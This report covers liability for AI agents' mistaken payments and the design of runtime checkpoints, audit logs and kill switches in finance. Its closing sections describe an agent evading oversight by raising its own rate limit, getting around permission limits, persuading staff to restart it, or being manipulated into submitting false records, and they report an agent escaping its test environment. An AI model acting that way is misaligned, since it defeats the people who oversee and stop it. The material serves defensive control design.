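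Sellers seem uneasy about their liability when an agent spends wrongly. The Payments Association surveyed 100 senior staff at UK online retailers, and 41% were very confident in the liability frameworks for agents' purchases. A quarter listed liability and disputed payments among their three main concerns.

### Claims against the bank and the supplier

The customer's best claim is against the bank. The bank knew the limit, so it will find it hard to argue that the customer consented to £3,000. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank generally has to refund all of it, though the customer couldn't fairly keep both the refund and the cottage. If the agent had instead booked the wrong week for £1,150, which is within the limit, the customer would have to argue that the bank provided the service without reasonable care.

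A company might argue that the AI acted independently. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

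In a Californian version of the cottage case, the bank could show that the supplier changed the model without notice, and the supplier could show that the bank had no hard limit, but neither could blame the model. If both were at fault under tort law, the customer could generally collect the full financial loss from either one and leave them to divide it.

The statute changes less than it might seem to, because everyone in California was already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted. Baker Botts stresses that the statute does not create strict liability, so a claimant still has to prove the other elements of the claim. The statute applies to anyone who "used" the AI, which presumably includes a shopper whose agent harms a seller.

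Suing the supplier directly is harder because the customer has no contract with it, and courts in England and the US often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties without a contract. A US hiring case suggests one way around this. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In May 2025 the judge let the claimant notify other older applicants so that they could join. These are early rulings about discrimination law, but an AI supplier whose model decides on loans for a bank might face a similar claim.

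The EU's main attempt to make such claims easier was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which it has withdrawn, according to AIhub. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. An injured person may therefore be able to sue the maker of a faulty AI system without proving negligence, while someone whose agent overspends has to rely on national law.

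### Terms that move the loss

Firms can try to shift these losses to customers through their terms, for example by stating that the customer "accepts all transactions made by the agent". UK banks can't contract out of a consumer's right to a refund for an unauthorised payment, and US law voids waivers of the rights that Regulation E implements. But the term might still shift losses indirectly, if a court takes it to mean that the customer consented to whatever the agent chose.

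UK consumer law also protects customers from unfair terms. A term isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. A term that makes customers pay for purchases they clearly prohibited seems likely to fail, but one that makes them pay for an unattractive cottage within their budget would be more likely to stand. Businesses have much less protection, so a company whose own agent overpays a supplier will usually be bound by the contract.

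The bank's contract with its AI supplier is likely to matter more, because one faulty update can affect thousands of customers at once. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the bank pays £400,000 a year and a faulty update causes 10,000 wrong bookings with an average loss of £300, the total loss is £3m, of which the bank could recover at most £400,000, or about 13%.

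English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for large companies that had lawyers. The supplier also has a fair argument for the cap. It charges perhaps a fraction of a penny for each request, and it can't price a risk that the bank controls, since it doesn't know whether the bank will use the answer to suggest a cottage or pay for one.

According to Aveni, a contract can transfer financial liability but not regulatory liability. The FCA could still fine a bank that had negotiated a full indemnity.

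### Should the deploying firm pay first?

One solution is to make the firm that deploys the agent compensate the customer, then recover what it can from others. The customer in the cottage case can't know whether the bank's instructions or the supplier's update caused the mistake. The bank has the logs and the contract with the supplier, and it could have prevented the loss by blocking any payment above £1,200.

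The bank can also spread the cost. Suppose 200,000 customers each make 50 payments a year through the agent, and one payment in 20,000 goes wrong, with an average loss of £300. That is 500 wrong payments and £150,000 in losses a year, or 75p per customer. Most people would pay 75p to avoid a small chance of losing £300.

A regulator can make firms pay before anyone has settled who was most at fault, as the UK already does for fraud. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000, and the sender's and recipient's firms split the cost equally. The scheme doesn't cover mistaken payments by an AI agent where no fraud is involved.

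There are decent objections to making firms always reimburse customers. Customers who know they will get their money back may set careless limits, and some will falsely claim that the agent misunderstood them. A small firm could fail if a supplier's update caused thousands of losses in one night. Firms might also ask customers to confirm every payment. According to A&O Shearman, the Mills Review expected firms to do this when they can't clearly allocate liability for a loss caused by someone else's agent. A clear rule would remove that uncertainty, but a firm that always has to pay would still have reason to demand confirmation.

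Others would put more of the loss on developers. The think tank interface argues that developers should bear responsibility when an agent's autonomy significantly limits the user's control, just as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car is autonomous enough. The analogy suits a company that sells a finished shopping agent, but it fits the supplier in the cottage case less well. A carmaker designs the whole car, while this supplier provided one component and had no say over the bank's payment limits.

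Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* describes a third option, in which firms that deploy certain high-risk systems have to buy insurance or pay into a fund for victims. Payouts would be quick because nobody would have to prove fault. But if every firm contributed the same amount, a bank that sets a hard limit on its agents' spending would subsidise one that doesn't. To avoid this, contributions would have to reflect each firm's record, and insurers don't yet have many years of data on agents' mistakes to base prices on.

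For consumer payments, making the deploying firm pay first looks like the best of these options. But the customer should bear the result of a choice the mandate allowed, such as booking a dull cottage for £1,150, and the firm should be able to recover a fair share from a supplier that changed the model without notice. That recovery might need legislation, because liability caps would otherwise prevent it and many AI suppliers are outside the regulatory perimeter. The rule would also have to cover technology companies that offer agents directly to the public, because otherwise customers of the least regulated providers would have the least protection.

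## How do these duties translate into a kill switch and an audit trail?

A firm can meet many of these duties with a software checkpoint between the AI agent and the systems that move money. The checkpoint compares each proposed action with the agent's limits, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the result. A kill switch makes the checkpoint block every action, but the firm also needs a plan for actions the agent has already started.

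| Duty | Control that meets it | Evidence an examiner might ask for | Law or guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent within its limits | Hard limits on size, total and rate | The live settings and a list of blocked actions | Law for trading orders; mostly guidance for other agents |
| Get approval for risky acts | Approval triggers outside the agent | A sample of transactions that should have stopped, and how long approvers took | Guidance |
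| Be able to stop the system | A kill switch | The timed results of the last test | Law for algorithmic trading in the EU and UK, and for high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027; guidance elsewhere |
| Give the agent only the access it needs | Separate credentials that expire quickly | The agent's permissions, next to the ones it has used | Mostly guidance |
| Confirm the payer's identity | Strong customer authentication or a valid exception | The bank's authentication record | Law in the EU and UK |
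| Let people challenge a credit refusal | Reviewers who can overturn it | Response times and the share of refusals reversed | Law in the EU and UK |
| Keep records | A log the agent can't alter | One transaction, reconstructed in full | Law for the transaction; mostly guidance for the agent's process |
| Control changes | A fixed model version, retested before each update | Who approved the change, and the test results | Law for trading software in the EU and UK; mostly guidance elsewhere |
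| Name a responsible person | An owner for each agent | Dated decisions by that person | Law for senior managers at most UK financial firms and for supervisors at US brokers |
| Spend only what management authorised | One running total across all advertising platforms | Invoices compared with the authorised budget | Law for US listed companies; otherwise mainly contract |

A control can exist on paper and be missing from the live system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard profile for each agent that would expose such gaps. The profile lists the source of each claim, such as a test, the system's settings or only an unverified statement from the agent's owner. If a policy gives an agent read-only access but its login also lets it make changes, the profile records the conflict.

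The control must also be able to stop the action. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, separates the point where software decides whether an action should proceed from the point where software enforces that decision. Many companies have only the first. Their fraud model might give a payment a risk score of 97 out of 100, and the payment still goes out. Knight Capital's $2m account limit failed in 2012 for the same reason.

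### How SAFR checks an action

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's MAS published a fairly complete design for such a checkpoint in the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it wrote with financial institutions and technology companies. "Runtime" means the checks happen while the agent is working, in addition to tests before launch and audits afterwards.

Suppose an agent proposes to pay $50,000 to a new supplier. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the components that would handle the request:

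1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision.
2. The checkpoint matches the agent to its entry in a register. An agent that isn't in the register gets no further.
3. The checkpoint retrieves the relevant rules from a "controls repository". They can come from regulation, the firm's policies, the product's rules and the user's mandate.
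4. A "disposition engine" compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. An audit log records the decision. The payment goes ahead only if the outcome allows it.

The four outcomes could work like this for a payment agent. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | $2,000 to a supplier the firm pays every month |
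| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | The same payment, a week earlier than usual |
| Escalate | A person decides | $50,000 to a new supplier |
| Deny | The checkpoint blocks the action | Any payment to a company under sanctions |

"Observe" is best for actions the firm can reverse. It is a weak safeguard for payments, because flagging a payment doesn't recover the money.

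*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) divides the rules into generic ones and ones specific to AI. Generic rules, such as exposure limits, give a definite answer, while AI-specific rules, such as a check on whether the agent's evidence is good enough, often give only a probability. A firm would be wise to use the generic rules to cap its losses and the AI-specific rules to decide which payments to review more closely.

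### When a person has to decide

Boksic lists five factors that SAFR uses to choose the outcome: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly the action could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The $50,000 payment is risky on at least three of these because it is large, hard to reverse and goes to someone the firm has never paid.

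The white paper criticises how firms now escalate decisions, through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". None of these has a deadline or leaves an audit record. Knight's staff overlooked 97 emails about the fault in the firm's system.

A better request would name the rule that the payment triggered, show the invoice and give the approver a deadline, such as two hours. The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Refusing a supplier payment is the safer default, since the agent can ask again in the morning. If the agent has blocked a suspicious card payment, keeping the block may be the safer default.

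Human approvers need checking too. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how people actually supervise it. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as working without human approval, even if its settings require it. They also suggest testing reviewers with deliberately faulty proposals.

### What SAFR records, and who writes the record

SAFR's audit log is append-only, so the system can add entries but not change old ones. Each entry contains the envelope, the mandate, the outcome, the rules applied, the basis for the outcome and the time each stage took. The log should be independent of anyone with an interest in how people later describe the events, which rules out a log that the agent writes.

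The envelope is less independent because the agent fills it in. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that an attacker who manipulates the agent could make it submit a false but perfectly consistent account.

Firms can connect an agent to SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. In "native integration", the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the requests that the agent sends to other systems. The gateway can record the agent's actual requests but may not capture the reasons for them, so the most useful record probably combines both methods. Boksic, writing for Treblle, which sells such software, also recommends an independent record of these requests.

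### SAFR's status and use cases

SAFR has less force than the risk management guidelines that MAS issued in October. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not signal future guidance or expectations. Banks in Singapore don't have to follow it or explain why they haven't.

Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes three groups of use cases:

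- Payments and treasury: agents carry out routine transactions within a mandate.
- Wealth management: agents review documents and write structured assessments, which speeds up compliance reviews.
- Client engagement: agents produce insights about clients and draft material for staff to use.

According to Fintech News Singapore, the examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Only the first group clearly involves autonomous financial decisions. Mastercard and Visa also helped write the white paper, so the examples are better evidence that firms can build such checkpoints than that the checkpoints catch mistakes.

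*Article 14 at runtime*, an opinion post on Futurium, a European Commission website, argues that EU law already points towards a similar design. It accepts that the AI Act prescribes no technical architecture, but says the Act's duties imply that every consequential action needs a recorded decision to permit it, deny it or send it to a person. That reading is plausible but untested, and it would apply only to high-risk systems such as credit scoring.

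### Forty payments in three minutes

A hypothetical company lets its agent pay suppliers up to £10,000 per payment and £100,000 a day. A fault makes the agent attempt 40 payments of £4,900 in three minutes, or one every 4.5 seconds. The table shows how much money would leave the company's account under each control alone.

| Control | First payment it stops | Time since the first payment | Money already paid |
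|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 per payment | None | – | £196,000 |
| £100,000 a day | The 21st | 90 seconds | £98,000 |
| Five payments a minute, then a pause | The 6th | 22.5 seconds | £24,500 |
| £10,000 a week per supplier, if all 40 go to one supplier | The 3rd | 9 seconds | £9,800 |
| One payment per invoice, if all 40 are for the same invoice | The 2nd | 4.5 seconds | £4,900 |

The limit on single payments doesn't stop any of these payments because each is less than half the limit. The daily cap does stop them, but it has to be high enough for the company's busiest day, so it allows a large loss on any other day. The rate limit catches the fault much earlier because it responds to the payments' speed, which is their most unusual feature.

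The rate limit has to pause the agent until a person restarts it. If it only slowed the agent to five payments a minute, £73,500 would still go out in the same three minutes, and the daily cap would again be the only limit on further payments.

The last two controls are the best in the table, but each catches only one kind of fault. Neither would stop the agent from paying 40 disputed invoices from 40 different suppliers, so the company needs all five controls.

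To stop duplicates, the checkpoint has to recognise when two requests are for the same payment. Programmers use an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the system acts on the request only once. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a checkpoint called MasuGate that attaches such a key to every request. In the company's case, the key should come from the supplier and invoice number. If a faulty agent could generate a new key for each attempt, the checkpoint would treat all 40 payments as different.

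MasuGate also never gives the agent a reusable permission. Otherwise, when several copies of the agent work at once, one could collect approvals while there was room under the daily cap and use them after the cap was reached.

A rate limit will sometimes stop legitimate payments. If the company pays 12 suppliers every Friday at noon, the sixth payment would pause the agent every week, and staff would soon get used to restarting it without checking the payments. The company could have a person approve the Friday list as one batch. For all other payments, it could set the limit slightly above the highest number made in any normal minute over the past few months.

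### The log entry for the pause

The checkpoint would write an entry like this when the agent attempts its sixth payment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:14:22.500 UTC |
| Agent | Supplier payments agent 07; model version 4.2; instructions version 31 |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Proposed action | Pay £4,900.00 to Harlow Packaging for invoice 20617 |
| Agent's stated reason | "Invoice is due today" |
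| Mandate | SP-11, approved by the finance director on 2 November 2026 |
| Totals before this request | Five payments in the last 60 seconds; £24,500 today |
| Rules passed | £10,000 per payment; £100,000 a day; no earlier payment for this invoice |
| Rule triggered | More than five payments in 60 seconds |
| Outcome | Payment denied; agent paused |
| Time taken to decide | 40 milliseconds |
| Next steps started | Revoke payment credentials; halt two sub-agents; alert the duty manager |
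| Link to the previous entry | A code calculated from that entry's contents |

The totals are probably the most useful field, because an auditor can use them to confirm that the rule worked properly and doesn't have to rerun anything. The entry also labels the agent's reason as the agent's own statement, since the invoice may not be due today.

The last field makes tampering visible. If someone changes the amount in an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should regularly send the latest code to a system that the log's administrators can't edit.

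This entry contains only the information available to the checkpoint at 10:14. The duty manager's response, the result of each next step and the restart need separate entries.

The company can't count on recreating any of this afterwards. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) tested AI agents in several configurations, and they never produced the same execution record twice. The most advanced model repeated its actions more often than smaller models did, but its records were no more repeatable. Han also tested two versions of a conventional credit model. Each reproduced its own decisions perfectly, but the current version couldn't recover a decision the old one had made.

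### What stopping an agent involves

EU and UK trading firms must be able to cancel all outstanding orders, but stopping an AI agent also involves revoking its access. The firm needs to revoke access first, because an agent that still has it can replace the cancelled orders.

1. Block new actions. The checkpoint refuses every request from the agent.
2. Revoke its credentials. These include passwords, card numbers and the digital tokens that let it into other systems. Some tokens keep working until they expire, even after the firm has closed the account behind them. At one payment every 4.5 seconds, a token with an hour left would allow 800 attempts. Hsu and colleagues include time-limited credentials in their list of controls for this kind of agent.
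3. Halt its sub-agents. An agent may have given part of its work to other agents with credentials of their own, and they can carry on without it. The firm needs a record of which agent started which, and a rule that a sub-agent's authority ends when its parent's does.
4. Cancel whatever is pending, such as unexecuted orders, scheduled payments and advertising campaigns.
5. Deal with what nobody can cancel.
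6. Save the evidence. Restarting a system may erase the text the agent was working from, so the firm should copy it first.

Payments cause the most trouble at step 5. In the UK and the EU, a payer generally can't revoke a payment order once the bank has received it. If the payment is scheduled for a later date, the payer can usually revoke it until the end of the business day before that date. UK bank transfers often arrive within seconds, so most or all of the £24,500 has probably gone by the time the agent pauses. The company can ask its bank to contact the recipients' banks, but it may have to sue a recipient who won't return the money.

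In trading, a kill switch can leave a position half finished. Suppose a fund's agent buys £5m of shares and is about to sell the same value of index futures, to protect the fund if the whole market falls. If someone stops the agent between the two trades, the fund holds the shares without the protection, and a 3% fall in the market would cost it roughly £150,000. The firm needs a person or a simple separate program that can complete the hedge or sell the shares.

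### Full shutdown or staged restriction

A firm could set up the graduated kill switch in the FSB's draft in three stages.

| Stage | Payment agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision | A person approves every payment | A person approves every order above a low limit |
| No new risk | It prepares payments but can't send them | It may only reduce existing positions |
| Full shutdown | It has no access to any system | It has no access, and staff manage its positions |

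Staged restriction keeps useful work going. At the second stage, the company's agent could still match invoices to purchase orders while staff sent the urgent payments themselves. Hsu and colleagues rank an agent's possible actions by how easily the firm can reverse them, which helps the firm decide which to remove first. Drafting an email is fully reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. Changing access permissions is also irreversible and is likely to increase other risks.

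But a staged restriction is best suited to problems the firm roughly understands. If a criminal may be controlling the agent, even letting it only reduce positions is dangerous, because the agent could sell everything at a terrible price. If a payment agent has an unexplained fault, the firm should also at least stop all the agent's payments, since paying a supplier a day late usually costs little. For a trading agent with open positions, the second stage is often the better first response, as long as the limits on its orders still work.

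Hsu and colleagues expect an agent that works without approval to have a "safe state" that it falls back to when it can't continue. They argue that if the firm has designed and tested this state well, the agent may be safer than one that hands over to a person who isn't paying attention.

### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

Any trained person on duty should be able to stop a payment agent alone, without asking its owner and without fear of punishment for a false alarm. A needless stop might delay a few invoices by an hour. The company's agent was spending about £65,000 a minute, so without a daily cap, a ten-minute discussion among managers would have cost about £650,000. Automatic limits should also be able to stop the agent, because nobody could have read an alert and reacted within 22.5 seconds.

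Fully shutting down a trading agent can be expensive, so the firm might let anyone on duty trigger the second stage but reserve the third, the full shutdown, for the risk team or the head of the trading desk. Someone with the authority to order a full shutdown has to be available whenever the agent trades, including on bank holidays.

Restarting should be harder. A sensible procedure would require:

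- an explanation of the fault, and a test showing that the firm has fixed it
- a comparison of the agent's records with the bank's, so that everyone knows which payments went through
- approval from two people, at least one of whom doesn't depend on the agent to meet a target
- lower limits for the first few days.

The comparison with the bank is easy to skip, but it probably prevents the most embarrassing failure. The agent may still have the other 35 payments in its queue and could send them as soon as it restarts.

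### How to test the switch

The simplest test uses a copy of the payment system with fake money. Staff start the agent on a long list of payments, press the switch halfway through and measure how long it takes for payments to stop. They should also count any actions sub-agents take after the switch is pressed. A firm that has never run this test may find that a stop it assumed was immediate takes several minutes.

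A copy can differ from the live system in ways a test on the copy misses, so the firm should also run an occasional drill on the live system, using £1 payments to an account it owns. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the agent's tools or permissions. Hsu and colleagues treat changes like these as a reason to withdraw or narrow earlier claims about an agent's reliability.

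Some tests should break the checkpoint. ISACA warns that an intervention layer can become a new point of failure if nobody has defined what it does when part of it stops working. If the database with the daily totals goes down, the checkpoint could refuse or allow every payment. Refusing is clearly better for supplier payments. For a trading firm that needs to hedge, refusing every trade could be costly, so the firm needs a backup route with its own small limit.

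Firms also need to test the people who would respond. A firm could trigger an unannounced alert at three in the morning to see who answers and whether they know how to stop the agent. The FSB's draft describes a library of disaster scenarios that UK financial firms and authorities maintain together. The library's 2026 edition includes a criminal who uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and make unauthorised transactions. This scenario is particularly useful for testing a kill switch, because the criminal could use one of the fake accounts to turn the agent back on.

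### When many firms stop at once

Staged restriction and a separate hedging program can reduce the harm from one firm's sudden halt, but they help less if many firms stop together. For example, thirty trading firms might use agents that run on the same AI model, and a faulty update could trigger all their limits in the same minute. If those firms had been buying, sellers would have far fewer buyers.

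Something similar has happened with conventional algorithms. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC later found that many automated trading systems had paused when prices moved sharply, and that some firms then reduced their trading or withdrew. With so few buyers left, some shares briefly traded for a penny.

This is a serious objection to relying only on each firm's own kill switch, but evidence from the same day also supports trading halts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a major share index future for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. An exchange's pause stops buyers and sellers together and gives them time to think, whereas a firm's kill switch removes only that firm's orders, which can leave the market more lopsided.

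Keeping a faulty agent trading for the sake of the market would be a mistake, since Knight's and Citigroup's runaway orders also disrupted prices. Firms can instead make simultaneous failures less likely. For example, they could try a new model version on 5% of their trades for a week before using it for the rest, and avoid copying each other's thresholds. The FSB's draft also describes firms securely sharing information about AI incidents and near misses, which could warn the other 29 firms about a bad update. Only exchanges and regulators can see whether many firms would stop at the same price, so addressing that risk is mostly up to them.

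### A switch the agent can't reach

A kill switch is unreliable if the agent can change it. Even without a drive to survive, an agent that has to finish its payments by noon may treat a pause as an obstacle. If it has permission to edit settings, it could raise the rate limit from five to 500. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July, so an agent may also get around the limits on its permissions.

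The switch therefore needs to run on a separate system with separate credentials, and the agent's login should not allow it to change permissions, restart services or create accounts. The firm can test this by telling a copy of the agent to turn off its own limits. If the copy succeeds, the firm cannot rely on the switch to stop the agent.

An agent could also get around the switch by emailing an employee that the pause is an error and asking for a restart, and the message could be persuasive. Requiring two people and a comparison with the bank's records before a restart helps, because neither depends on anything the agent writes.

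The company can also place one limit outside its own systems. If its bank caps the agent's account at £100,000 a day and requires a call from two directors to raise the cap, the cap still holds even if the company's own checkpoint fails.
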